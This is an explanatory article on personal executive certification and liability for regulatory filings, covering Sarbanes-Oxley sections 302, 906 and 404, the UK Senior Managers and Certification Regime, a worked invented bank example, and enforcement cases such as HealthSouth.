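# Personal executive certification and liability for regulatory filings: Sarbanes-Oxley, the UK Senior Managers Regime, and AI developers

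## Why two countries made executives answer by name

Executive certification is a legal device that ties a company's official statements to named people. A chief executive signs a statement that a document is accurate, or a manager accepts in writing the responsibility for running part of the business properly, and the law then holds that person accountable as well as the company. Two countries have built large regimes on this idea. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the top two officers of companies that report to the securities regulator to certify each annual and quarterly report. In the United Kingdom, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), in force for banks since 2016, requires financial firms to put a named senior person in charge of each important responsibility. These regimes offer two models for extending the device to other industries,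 such as the development of advanced AI.

Both regimes grew out of the complaint that when a firm told investors or its regulator something false and other people lost money, the chief executive would say he did not know. Sometimes this is true, because nobody at the top of a large bank sees every loan. But outsiders find the excuse hard to disprove, and a boss who expects trouble can arrange not to hear about it. Fining the company is an awkward substitute, because the shareholders bear the fine and they may be the people the false statement misled.

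### Filings, falsehoods and states of mind

Calder Bank, an invented example, takes deposits in London and lists its shares in New York. Bad loans to property developers will cost it $400 million, but it reported a loss of only $40 million on them in its annual report.

That report is a regulatory filing, a document that a firm must by law give to an official body. The main filings for US listed companies, all public, are the annual report (Form 10-K), the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) and a shorter notice of important events in between (Form 8-K).

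The $40 million figure is a material misstatement, meaning a false statement or omission important enough to affect a reasonable reader's decision. Under the US Supreme Court's test, from *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A missing $360 million would matter to someone thinking of buying Calder's shares, but the wrong floor number for the Leeds office would not. It would also be a material omission if Calder gave the right total but left out that a single insolvent borrower owed half of its remaining loans.

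An internal control is a procedure inside the firm that prevents or catches errors. At Calder it might be a rule that somebody outside the lending department values every doubtful loan before the accounts close. Without that rule, the lenders value their own loans, and the $40 million can reach the annual report without any executive lying. Controls matter so much in both regimes because a chief executive cannot check every loan herself but can confirm that somebody does.

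Then there is the question of what was in her head. US lawyers use the word scienter for the guilty state of mind that a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. The possibilities form a ladder, and Calder's chief executive could be on any rung of it when she signs:

- **Negligence.** She fails to take the care that a competent chief executive would take. A paper on the property loans is in her inbox and she signs without opening it.
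- **Recklessness.** She sees a serious risk that the figure is wrong and goes ahead. The finance chief has told her that nobody checked the property loans.
- **Knowledge.** She has read the $400 million estimate, believes it, and signs a report that gives $40 million.
- **Wilfulness.** She knows that the figure is false and that signing it is unlawful, and she does it on purpose, having ordered staff to rewrite the estimate.

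The boundaries between levels of fault are unclear in practice. US judges often find recklessness where a danger was so obvious that the defendant must have seen it, and they have never settled on one meaning of "wilful". Still, the level required matters a great deal, because ignorance is a complete defence to a charge that requires knowledge but not to one of negligence. The US criminal provision on false certificates requires at least knowledge and has a higher maximum penalty for wilfulness. Liability under the UK duty on senior managers depends on whether they took reasonable steps, a standard much closer to negligence.

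### From Enron to the sworn statement

Enron, an energy trading company that had kept debts off its books through partnerships run by its finance chief, went bankrupt in December 2001. On 14 June 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports, as it later recounted in its final rule. The proposal came before WorldCom, a telecoms company, disclosed on 25 June that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment.

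Two days after that disclosure, the SEC issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* instead of waiting for its own rule. It used its power to investigate, which let it demand statements immediately, without the public comment period that a new rule needs. The order mentioned "accounting irregularities" but blamed no company by name. It applied to companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. The SEC (2002) first counted 945 of them, and the list it posted a month later had 947.

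Each chief executive and finance chief had to either swear that the company's latest annual report and everything filed since were accurate, or describe under oath the facts that made such a statement incorrect. Each also had to say whether they had reviewed the statement with the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. The SEC's sample oath shows that the two officers signed separate forms before a notary, so neither could rely on the other's signature. SEC staff warned that if an officer edited the form's wording, they might treat it as an explanation of why the reports were wrong.

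Harvey Pitt, the SEC's chairman, called the order an "unprecedented step". Lawyers told Information Age (2002) that it could expose executives to criminal perjury charges as well as civil fraud charges. CNN/Money (2002) reported that General Electric's chief executive and finance chief had signed by 31 July. The deadline for 704 of the companies was 14 August, but only 87 had filed about a week before it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. An SEC spokeswoman said companies tend to wait until the deadline, which is plausible, though careful officers also had good reason to use the time for checking.

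By then Congress had added two certification requirements of its own, in sections 302 and 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002. For a few weeks the rules were confusing. A client memo of 9 August from the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels, *CEOs and CFOs Required to Certify SEC Reports* (2002), described three separate requirements: the one-off SEC order, section 906, which applied immediately, and section 302, which would apply only after the SEC issued rules, due by 29 August. An officer of a large company with a quarterly report due on 14 August had to meet the first two on the same day.

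*Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the Act had largely superseded the SEC's June proposal, since Congress had dictated the form of the certificate. The new rule made certification a quarterly requirement for about 20,000 issuers, whereas the order had covered 947. Companies also had to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures for getting the information needed for a filing to the people who prepare and sign it.

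### From the bank rescues to the named manager

In Britain, the move to personal accountability began instead with the failure of banks in 2007 and 2008, among them Northern Rock, Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS. *Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, put the peak public cash outlay on rescues at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

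The LIBOR scandal followed. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate used in loans and financial contracts around the world, and its administrators calculated it from banks' estimates of what they would pay to borrow from one another. Traders at several banks had persuaded colleagues to submit false estimates that suited their trading positions. After regulators fined Barclays for this in June 2012, Parliament set up the Commission in July, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie.

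The Commission was unimpressed by the evidence it took from industry leaders. "Ignorance was offered as the main excuse," it wrote, adding that the ignorance was not always accidental, because executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see. Those who could not plead ignorance argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so no one person was to blame. The Commission called this the *Murder on the Orient Express* defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects turn out to be guilty. It wanted executives to have an incentive to know what was happening on their watch.

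Britain already vetted individuals under the Approved Persons Regime. The Commission judged that the regime gave a "largely illusory" impression of control, because regulators approved people for roles without anyone assigning them meaningful responsibilities, and some of those involved in LIBOR fell outside it. The Commission wrote that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned", a phrase the Bank of England quoted in its reply. The Commission proposed to assign every key responsibility in a bank to one senior individual, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee.

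Two further recommendations were harsher. The first, which the UK government adopted, was to make reckless misconduct by senior bankers a criminal offence. The second was to reverse the burden of proof, so that after a successful case against a bank, its senior people would have to prove they had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament legislated for a version of this reversal but dropped it before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove its case.

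The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, backed the main design. The FCA (2013) wanted each senior person to accept a written statement of responsibilities, so that a named individual would be accountable for each key risk. At the time, the government planned to limit the regime to banks, building societies and credit unions. The regime came into force in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other authorised financial firms.

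### A document or an area of the firm

A US officer certifies a document, while a UK senior manager is accountable for an area of the firm.

At Calder Bank, the chief executive and the finance chief sign the US certificates, which cover the whole annual report, including pages about departments neither has visited. The head of property lending, whose team produced the $40 million figure, certifies nothing that the public sees. The two signers also certify the controls behind the report, but a case against them begins with the report's text: whether it was false, whether the falsehood was material, and what they knew when they signed. If Calder had lent recklessly but described its losses honestly, the report would have been accurate and its certificate true.

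In London, if the head of property lending holds a senior management function, she has a statement of responsibilities recording that she is responsible for the property loans. She can face sanctions for a breach of the rules in that area whether or not any filing contained a wrong number. Investigators will look at what she did over months or years, including which reports she asked for and how she responded to warnings. But she has not sworn to any figure, so if Calder sends the regulator a false return, investigators will have a description of her job but no signed statement from her about the return.

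For misstatements, the US design is more specific than the UK one but covers less. A US prosecutor can point to an exact sentence that the executive signed, but that certification does not cover what the executive tells a supervisor in a meeting. The UK design covers such conversations and applies to more people, but enforcing it involves arguing over what counted as reasonable. UK supervisors also have something close to the American signature. By 2013, the FCA was already requiring individuals to attest that a firm had finished fixing a problem or that its controls were fit for purpose, and it said that year that it would continue to do so.

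In the United States, "certification" means an officer's signed statement about a filing, while in the UK's SM&CR it means a check on staff. *SM&CR Phase 2* (National Law Review, 2026) divides the UK regime into three parts: approval of senior managers, basic conduct rules for almost all staff, and the Certification Regime. Under the third part, a firm confirms every year that people below senior manager level whose jobs could cause harm are fit and proper to do them. Calder might certify a trader or a mortgage adviser, but the certificate would cover the person and not the accuracy of any document.

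In October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing the Certification Regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms told the Treasury the certificate had become a formality. About 139,000 people hold FCA certificates, according to Legal 500's *Significant Changes To The Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2026). The change depends on a bill that was still in committee in the House of Commons in November. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) reports that the FCA has suggested the name "Senior Managers and Conduct Rules regime", which would keep the initials SMCR but drop the confusing word "certification". Under the proposal, named senior managers would remain accountable as before.

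### What the law already forbade

Lying in a regulatory filing was already illegal in both countries before they introduced the new regimes. In the United States, senior officers already signed their companies' reports and could be liable for material misstatements under the general antifraud rules. When the SEC first proposed certification, it expected the requirement only to reinforce a responsibility that officers already had, according to Faegre Baker Daniels. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 had long made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a regulator materially false information. UK regulators could also fine individuals or ban them from the industry, but according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, it was unclear which individual was responsible for a failure.

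It is unclear what a personal commitment adds to an existing prohibition. A signature might provide evidence, since it makes it harder for an officer to claim that the document was someone else's responsibility. It might also lead an officer whose own name is at stake to ask who valued the property loans before she signs. But a chief executive who is already willing to commit fraud has little reason to balk at one more false signature. Certification probably influences careless or wilfully incurious people in less senior positions. When the SEC adopted its certification rule, it estimated that the paperwork would take about five hours and cost $1,125 per report, or $68.6 million in total. According to GAO's summary, the SEC believed the benefits were significant but found them difficult to quantify.

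## What US officers sign, and the work behind the signature

The SEC's five hours were for "reading and thinking critically about" each report, in the words of the August 2002 release that adopted the rule. The SEC expected companies to already have procedures for collecting the information. At a large company, these procedures make up most of the work, take weeks and involve many people who never sign anything public. The text of the two certificates that the officers sign makes the purpose of these procedures clearer.

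### The section 302 certificate

In section 302, now in the U.S. Code as *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, Congress listed what officers must certify, and the SEC turned the list into a form. The form in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has five numbered paragraphs above a date and a signature, and the chief executive and chief financial officer each sign their own copy. They cannot make even trivial changes to the wording. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002) pointed out that the rule also bans anyone from signing for them under a power of attorney. According to SEC staff answers that the accounting firm PwC reproduces, whoever performs the chief executive's functions must sign, even if another person holds the title.

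In paragraph 1, the officer states that she has reviewed the report. The form doesn't define "reviewed", so it is unclear whether an hour with a 200-page document is enough. But an officer who never opened the report has signed a false statement, even if every number in the report is right.

In paragraph 2, Calder's chief executive states, "based on my knowledge", that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make the rest misleading. She does not certify that the report includes every important fact about the company. She may be able to sign a report that does not mention merger talks. But if the report describes the loan book as well diversified, she cannot leave out that one borrower owes half of it.

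In paragraph 3, the officer states, with the same knowledge qualifier, that the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's financial condition, results and cash flows. The SEC deliberately did not tie this statement to generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the American accounting rules, explaining in its 2002 release that Congress had wanted a broader standard. Officers have to choose suitable accounting policies, apply them properly and add whatever else investors need for a materially complete picture. So Calder's finance chief cannot defend a misleading loss figure just by showing that each entry followed GAAP. The SEC cited *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 appeal court decision, for the point that following GAAP may not satisfy the antifraud laws either.

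In paragraph 4, the officers accept responsibility for two kinds of control over how the report is produced. Disclosure controls cover everything the company has to report, including lawsuits and cyber attacks. Internal control over financial reporting covers only the procedures that make the accounts reliable. The officers state that they designed both kinds or supervised the people who did. They also state that they have evaluated the disclosure controls, and that the report gives their conclusions and describes any recent change with a material effect on internal control over financial reporting.

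The original certification let officers evaluate their disclosure controls at any date in the 90 days before filing. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003) changed this so that officers' conclusions describe the controls at the end of the reporting period. Some companies had hedged by writing that there was "no assurance" their controls would always work. According to the release, SEC staff asked them to state whether the controls were effective at a level of reasonable assurance.

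In paragraph 5, the officers certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about every significant deficiency and material weakness that their latest evaluation found in internal control over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A significant deficiency is less serious but still deserves the audit committee's attention.

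The officers must also have disclosed any fraud, "whether or not material", that involves management or employees with a significant role in those controls. If the accountant who approves Calder's journal entries has padded her expenses by $2,000, a trivial sum for a bank, the officers still have to tell the audit committee, because the accounts depend on her honesty. The SEC also expects officers to pass on problems they discover after the evaluation.

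The words "based on my knowledge" appear only in paragraphs 2 and 3, and an officer whose staff hid a false figure from her may have signed both truthfully. But in paragraph 4 she took responsibility for a system designed to bring such facts to her, and she gave a conclusion on whether it worked. Her ignorance is some evidence that the conclusion was wrong, though not proof, since a determined liar can get around a good system. Even so, paragraph 4 is the strongest response in either certificate to an executive's claim that he did not know.

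### The section 906 certificate

Section 906 put a second certificate directly into federal criminal law, as section 1350 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The chief executive and finance chief must certify in writing that each periodic report containing financial statements "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and that its information fairly presents, in all material respects, the company's financial condition and results. The certificate contains no statements about controls, auditors or fraud.

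Congress specified the content of the certification but not its exact form, so companies draft their own, usually in a paragraph, and both officers may sign the same sheet. Many companies add "to my knowledge", which is not in the statute but probably changes little, because the crime requires knowledge anyway. The phrase "fully complies" has no materiality limit, so on a literal reading an officer who signs knowing that a minor exhibit is missing commits a crime, though it is hard to imagine a prosecutor bringing that case.

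An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. For an officer who does so wilfully, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years. Congress did not define the difference. An officer who signs a report knowing it is false nearly always does so on purpose, so it is unclear to whom the lower maximums apply.

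Section 906 is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to officers who certify. An officer who refuses to sign still leaves the company with a defective filing and may well lose her job.

In the first year, companies delivered this certificate in at least five ways. Some sent it to the SEC as private correspondence, while others printed it at the foot of the report. After talking to the Department of Justice, the SEC required companies to attach both certificates to the report as exhibits from August 2003, so that investors and officials could find them. But companies "furnish" the section 906 certificate instead of filing it, so it falls outside section 18 of the Exchange Act, which lets investors sue over false statements in filed documents.

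| | Section 302 certificate | Section 906 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | Five paragraphs that the SEC prescribes word for word: review, accuracy, fair presentation, controls, disclosures to auditors and audit committee | The company's own wording, which must cover full compliance and fair presentation |
| **Reports** | Annual and quarterly reports, and amendments to them | Periodic reports that contain financial statements |
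| **Knowledge standard** | "Based on my knowledge" for accuracy and fair presentation; no such qualifier for review, controls or disclosures to auditors | No qualifier in the statutory wording, but the crime requires the officer to know that the report falls short |
| **Enforcer** | The SEC, in civil cases; investors can also sue under the general antifraud rules | The Department of Justice, in criminal cases |
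| **Penalty** | None in section 302 itself; the SEC relies on its general powers, including civil fines and bans on serving as an officer | Knowing: up to $1 million, 10 years, or both. Wilful: up to $5 million, 20 years, or both |

The SEC seldom pursues a section 302 violation without an underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020).

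### Which statements the certificates cover

Paragraph 2 of the section 302 certificate applies to the whole report. In an annual report, that includes the description of the business, legal proceedings, management's explanation of the results, and risk factors, the company's list of things that could go badly wrong. The SEC wrote in its 2002 release that it believed Congress wanted senior officers to certify material non-financial information as well. It coined the term "disclosure controls" partly to cover this information, since the older idea of internal control concerned the accounts. The SEC also warned that it could act against a company that neglected its disclosure controls even if no flawed disclosure followed.

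Suppose Calder warns in its risk factors that criminals could break into its payment system, when they already did so in May. A reader would take the warning to mean that no serious break-in had happened yet, so an officer who knew about the one in May could not truthfully sign paragraph 2, even if every figure in the accounts were right.

The certificate also covers text that the annual report incorporates from other documents. This often includes details of directors and executive pay from the proxy statement, the document companies send shareholders before a vote.

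Many statements that investors rely on fall outside both certificates. Officers do not certify Form 8-K, the notice of important events, because the SEC treats it as a current report rather than a periodic one. Companies often announce quarterly results in a press release attached to a Form 8-K before they file the quarterly report, so investors trade on numbers that no officer has yet certified. The certificates also do not cover earnings calls, interviews, websites or conversations with supervisors. Most privately owned companies, however large, do not file these reports, so the certification requirement does not apply to them. The general antifraud rules still apply to many uncertified statements. Officers are also responsible for part of the process behind these statements, since disclosure controls must cover Form 8-K and proxy statements even though the certificates do not.

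How often an officer signs each year depends on which forms the company files. The eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, in a copy from August 2026, applies the rule to Forms 10-K and 10-Q and to foreign companies' annual reports on Forms 20-F and 40-F. An officer of an American company therefore signs four times a year. A foreign company that files Form 20-F needs signatures only once a year, because it reports interim results on a form the rule does not cover. In the examples here, Calder files the American forms.

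US officers may have to sign fewer certificates each year. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one six-month report, Form 10-S, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Officers would still certify the new form, as EIN Presswire's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* (2026) notes, but a company that chose it would need two rounds of certificates a year instead of four. Final rules from the SEC's wider package for public companies are due in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

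### The section 404 report on internal control

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a separate document on a similar subject, an annual management report on the company's internal control over financial reporting. Under the SEC's 2003 rule, management accepts responsibility for the controls, names the framework it used to judge them, and assesses whether they were effective at the end of the financial year. The company's auditor also reports on the controls, although Congress later exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report. Rules under a 1991 banking law already required a similar management report from American deposit-taking institutions with assets of $500 million or more.

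Management makes the section 404 report within the annual report, and two officers make personal statements about the annual report in their certificates. An officer who knows that the section 404 report is false therefore cannot truthfully sign paragraph 2 of her section 302 certificate.

The scope also differs. Calder's procedure for telling the chief executive about a break-in is a disclosure control that management does not have to assess under section 404. A rule that someone outside the lending department must value doubtful loans does fall under section 404, because the accounts depend on it.

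The conclusions also differ in timing. Officers give one on disclosure controls every quarter, but management gives one on internal control over financial reporting only once a year. The SEC had proposed quarterly conclusions on both but dropped the idea, so between annual conclusions companies only have to report material changes in internal control over financial reporting. In the section 302 certificate for Calder's second-quarter report, the officers certify that they designed those controls to give reasonable assurance, which is a weaker statement than a new conclusion that the controls work.

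Companies that had not yet produced a section 404 report could omit some of the internal control wording from their certificates. Posner's *SOX 302 Certifications* reminded them to restore that wording with the first annual report that included the section 404 report.

### Following one fee up to the signature

The SEC expected each company to develop its own process for preparing for certification, suited to its business. It recommended only that companies set up a disclosure committee, which decides what is material and what the company must disclose. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide to preparing for the certificates, described corporate America as "still coming to grips" with the procedures. Many large companies now use something like the sequence below. Companies do not normally publish their internal statements, so it is hard to know how often each step goes wrong.

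In June, Calder's advisory division records a $30 million fee for arranging loans to a hotel chain. The fee raises the bank's second-quarter profit from $180 million to $210 million. Calder had told investors to expect about $200 million, so the fee would matter to them. But the division's head has given the hotel chain a side letter promising to refund the fee if the lenders pull out before 30 September. Under US accounting rules, Calder can count a refundable fee as revenue only if it probably won't have to reverse a significant part of that revenue later. The quarterly report is due on 9 August, 40 days after the quarter ends.

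**The disclosure committee** meets in early July. In its 2002 release, the SEC suggested members such as the chief accountant or controller, the general counsel, the head of risk, the head of investor relations and people from the business units. Calder's committee members assign parts of the draft to people who know the subject and list the transactions that require judgement. The list includes any fee above $10 million, so the hotel fee is on it from the first day, with the word "earned" beside it.

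Committees tend to start from the last report and update the numbers. This is sensible where nothing has changed, but Calder's old text on revenue doesn't mention refunds, because the bank had never offered one before. Comparing the two drafts would show the same sentences, even though the business now works differently.

Questionnaires then go to about sixty managers. One question is whether the manager's team has made any agreement with a customer outside the main contract. The division's head ticks "no". He may be lying, or he may consider the letter a courtesy, which the question is too vague to rule out. His finance manager has seen the letter and ticks "yes".

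Those conflicting answers are the first sign of trouble, and staff who only count the returned forms will miss them. Other warning signs are sixty identical sets of answers, or a long questionnaire that somebody finished in two minutes.

Next, the division's head and finance manager each sign a **sub-certification**, an internal statement about their own division worded much like the section 302 certificate. Carter Ledyard & Milburn point out that section 302 does not cover lower-level staff who sign these statements. A manager who signs a false one mostly risks losing his bonus or his job, although he could be liable for fraud under other laws.

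The statement is still useful because it makes a named person either report a problem or sign without mentioning it. The finance manager attaches an exception describing the fee and the side letter and noting that two of the five lenders have not committed. The division's head signs his copy between meetings without reading it. Signs that sub-certificates are going unread include the whole batch arriving in the last hour before the deadline, no division reporting an exception for years, or a manager signing for a team he left in April.

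These statements also leave responsibility with the two officers. The Code of Federal Regulations has a different certificate for asset-backed securities, such as bonds that repay investors from a pool of mortgages, and its signer can name outside parties whose information she reasonably relied on. The ordinary certificate has no such line, so Calder's chief executive may rely on her staff in practice but cannot say so in the certificate.

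The exception gets shorter on its way up. The division's head asks for "balanced" wording, and the finance manager's three sentences become "certain fees remain subject to customary conditions". The controller's staff copy this onto page 41 of a summary for the top officers. The chief executive would learn nothing from the sentence, though it is not exactly false. People can see the softening only if they compare the summary with the original, so a careful committee passes exceptions up in their original wording.

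**The review meeting** takes place in late July, a day before Calder plans to announce its results. The committee goes through the draft with the chief executive, the finance chief and the auditors. The general counsel asks what the customary conditions are, and the finance manager reads out the letter. The division's head argues that lenders always provide the money in the end. If the loans were nearly certain, Calder might be entitled to count the fee in June, so the finance chief asks for the lenders' emails. He finds that one lender is demanding new terms, takes the fee out and delays the announcement.

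If nobody had asked, the press release would have reported a profit of $210 million, and the chief executive would later have certified the same figure. She might have done so honestly, since nothing she read or heard mentioned a refund. Her conclusion that the disclosure controls were effective would have been harder to defend, because the news was on page 41 of her own summary in a form she could not understand.

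**The evidence file** records how the company reached its decision. Calder's file includes the side letter, the two conflicting questionnaires, the original exception, the lenders' emails and a note of who decided to remove the fee. Such a file can help an officer show later that she checked, but it can also help a prosecutor show what she knew, so a company may be tempted to keep only a tidy final memo. If every document in a file agrees with the outcome, or if staff created most of them after the filing date, the file is probably a reconstruction.

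The last step is for the officers to sign, on 8 August. Before they do, the committee asks the managers whether anything has changed in the two weeks since the review meeting, such as a new lawsuit.

An officer can also misuse the knowledge qualifier. If the finance chief had heard in June about "a letter on the hotel deal" and told his staff that he did not need to see it, he would be relying on the words "based on my knowledge" to keep his certificate true. This is risky because he may have been reckless, and judges in some cases treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Signs of deliberate ignorance are messages that end with a suggestion to talk by phone, or briefing papers that repeatedly go no higher than one level below the officer who signs.

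Removing the fee corrects the profit figure, but the officers must still comply with paragraph 5. Calder's controls allowed a manager to promise a $30 million refund without telling the accountants. The officers must decide whether that gap is a significant deficiency or a material weakness, and in either case tell the auditors and the audit committee. If the division's head hid the letter to inflate revenue, the officers must report that as fraud too, even though the published accounts are accurate.

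## Proving a certificate false and punishing the signer in the United States

Suppose Calder's finance chief had never asked for the lenders' emails. The bank reports a profit of $210 million, both officers sign on 8 August, and the hotel loans fall through in September. The report was wrong, but the officers did not necessarily break the law. Prosecutors, the SEC and investors have five main ways to pursue them, which differ mostly in how much the accuser has to prove about what the officers knew.

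| Route | Who uses it | What they must prove | What the signer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 906 | Justice Department | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the report fell short and the officer knew it when certifying | Liberty, and a criminal fine |
| Rule 13a-14, the SEC's rule on section 302 certificates | SEC | On the balance of probabilities, that the officer certified a false or misleading report | A civil fine and any gains from the violation |
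| Section 304 | SEC | That the company had to restate its accounts because of somebody's misconduct | A year's bonuses and share-sale profits |
| Officer and director bar | SEC | Usually fraud, plus conduct that shows the officer is unfit | The right to help run any public company |
| Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule | Investors | A material falsehood, scienter, reliance and a resulting loss | Damages, though companies and insurers usually pay them |

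### HealthSouth and the criminal charge

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation clinics and surgery centres based in Birmingham, Alabama. The Justice Department's 2003 indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, alleged that he and his staff had added about $2.7 billion of fictitious income to the company's books since 1996.

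HealthSouth billed insurers more than it expected to collect, then subtracted the difference from its revenue. Accounting staff allegedly made false entries that reduced the amount subtracted, which raised profit, and balanced the books with assets that didn't exist, including about $370 million of cash. They allegedly made few false entries for clinics in states where regulators required separate audits. Reeves (2005), who covered the trial for the Associated Press, reported that insiders called the profit shortfall the "hole" and the invented numbers "dirt" or "pixie dust".

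HealthSouth's first quarterly report under section 906 was due in August 2002. The Justice Department alleged that by then some of the accounting staff had refused to make any more false entries, and that Weston Smith, the finance chief, balked at signing the report. Scrushy allegedly persuaded him by promising that they would "not play games anymore" and by offering him the top finance job at a largely fraud-free division that they planned to spin off. Smith signed, went to prosecutors the following March, and pleaded guilty to charges that included certifying a false report. A judge later sentenced him to 27 months in prison.

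Smith was one of 15 former executives who pleaded guilty. They included all five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs, who all testified that Scrushy had led the scheme. Prosecutors cut the counts against him from 85 to 58 in September 2004, before the case reached the jury, according to The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005). Three of the 58 rested on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as LawFuel's *District Court Judge Karen O. Bowdre issued a ruling upholding* reported. Scrushy's lawyers argued that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague because Congress had not defined "willfully", but Judge Karon Bowdre ruled that jurors could decide what he had intended.

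One of the three counts accused Scrushy of pressing a former executive to sign a false certificate, and the judge threw it out near the end of the trial, according to the magazine CFO. Colleagues signed the third-quarter report because Scrushy had given up the chief executive's title for part of late 2002, but prosecutors alleged that he had caused its false certification. By the time of the verdict, certification was "one out of 36 counts", the law professor John Coffee told the Los Angeles Times (2005).

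On certification, the jury had to decide whether HealthSouth's reports failed to present its finances fairly and, if so, whether Scrushy willingly certified them knowing that. Judge Bowdre had set out these two questions in a ruling before the trial, CFO reported. The first question was easy because the defence accepted that there had been a fraud, which it blamed on the finance chiefs. Scrushy's lawyers said that one of them, Bill Owens, had run the scheme and hidden it from Scrushy for years. They also attacked Owens for secretly recording conversations with Scrushy for the government. Scrushy did not testify.

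On the fourth day the jurors told the judge they could not agree and asked her to explain the conspiracy count "in layman terms", according to the Associated Press' *Scrushy Jury Can't Agree* (2005). After about a month the judge replaced a sick juror and told the jury to start again. On 28 June 2005, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all counts.

Eight jurors told reporters that they had not believed key witnesses and had seen no substantial evidence tying Scrushy to the fraud. One had expected "something more than hearsay". Alice Martin, the US attorney, was shocked, but CNN Money (2005) reported that she accepted that her team had not shown wilful criminal conduct. Some observers blamed the choice of Birmingham as the venue, because Scrushy was well known there and had become visible in black churches after his indictment. Jurors said race had played no part.

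Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for a false report, and hardly anyone disputed this. To show that he knew it was false, prosecutors relied on witnesses who had admitted to years of lying and hoped for shorter sentences. There was no clear paper trail, according to a University of Wollongong page on the trial. This problem is common in fraud cases because conspirators avoid writing things down, and usually only the people who attended a secret meeting can describe it.

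But prosecutors can win such cases. Three months earlier, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive of WorldCom, who also said he had not known about the fraud. The main witness against him was also a finance chief who had pleaded guilty.

Scrushy fared worse in civil cases. In 2006 Alabama's Supreme Court upheld an order that he repay about $48 million in bonuses because HealthSouth had not actually made the profits on which they were based. The SEC settled with him in 2007 for $81 million and a bar from serving as an officer or director for at least five years. In 2009 a state judge sitting without a jury found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9 billion. He eventually went to prison, but for bribery. JURIST's *Former Alabama governor, ex-HealthSouth CEO convicted of bribery, fraud* (2006) describes a $500,000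 payment towards a governor's campaign debts in exchange for a seat on a board that regulated hospitals.

Prosecutors have since won a contested certification case. In 2017 a New York jury convicted Brian Block, the finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, on six counts, including two for false certificates. Colleagues testified that he had typed made-up numbers into a spreadsheet the night before a filing. They too had admitted crimes, but this time the jury also had the spreadsheet as evidence.

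### What the SEC can do with a false certificate

The SEC need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and it can act against an officer whom prosecutors would leave alone. Its clearest authority to do so is *SEC v. Jensen*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve had been chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a Californian company that made equipment for cleaning groundwater. The company restated its results, and the SEC sued both men for fraud and for certifying false reports. A trial judge sitting without a jury ruled in their favour.

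The Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can sue officers who sign false or misleading certificates, as Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion* explains. Rule 13a-14 requires officers to include a certificate with each report, and the court rejected the defence's argument that an officer who had signed one had complied, whether or not it was true. It sent the case back for a jury trial.

*Jensen* did not settle how much an officer must have known. If nobody had told Calder's chief executive about the side letter, she could use the knowledge qualifier to defend her certification of the report's accuracy, but not her certification of controls.

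The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn reviewed five years of SEC cases in 2007 and found that the agency typically alleged a fraud and then "piled on" the certification charge. Its main example was Tenet Healthcare, a hospital company. The SEC alleged that Tenet's executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare payments to hit profit targets and hidden this from investors. Tenet paid $10 million without admitting the allegations. The executives the SEC sued had all signed sub-certifications, but the firm considered these irrelevant because the same people were responsible for the financial reporting. It found no case in which the SEC had treated a false sub-certification as a violation of section 302.

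That review is old, and at least one case since then has come closer to a pure certification case. In 2014 the SEC accused Marc Sherman and Edward Cummings, the chief executive and former finance chief of a small computer equipment company called QSGI, of signing false statements about internal controls and hiding defects in those controls from the auditors. It did not allege that the company had published a false profit figure. Cummings settled for a $23,000 penalty and a five-year bar. The small fine suggests why such cases are rare, since an investigation can cost far more.

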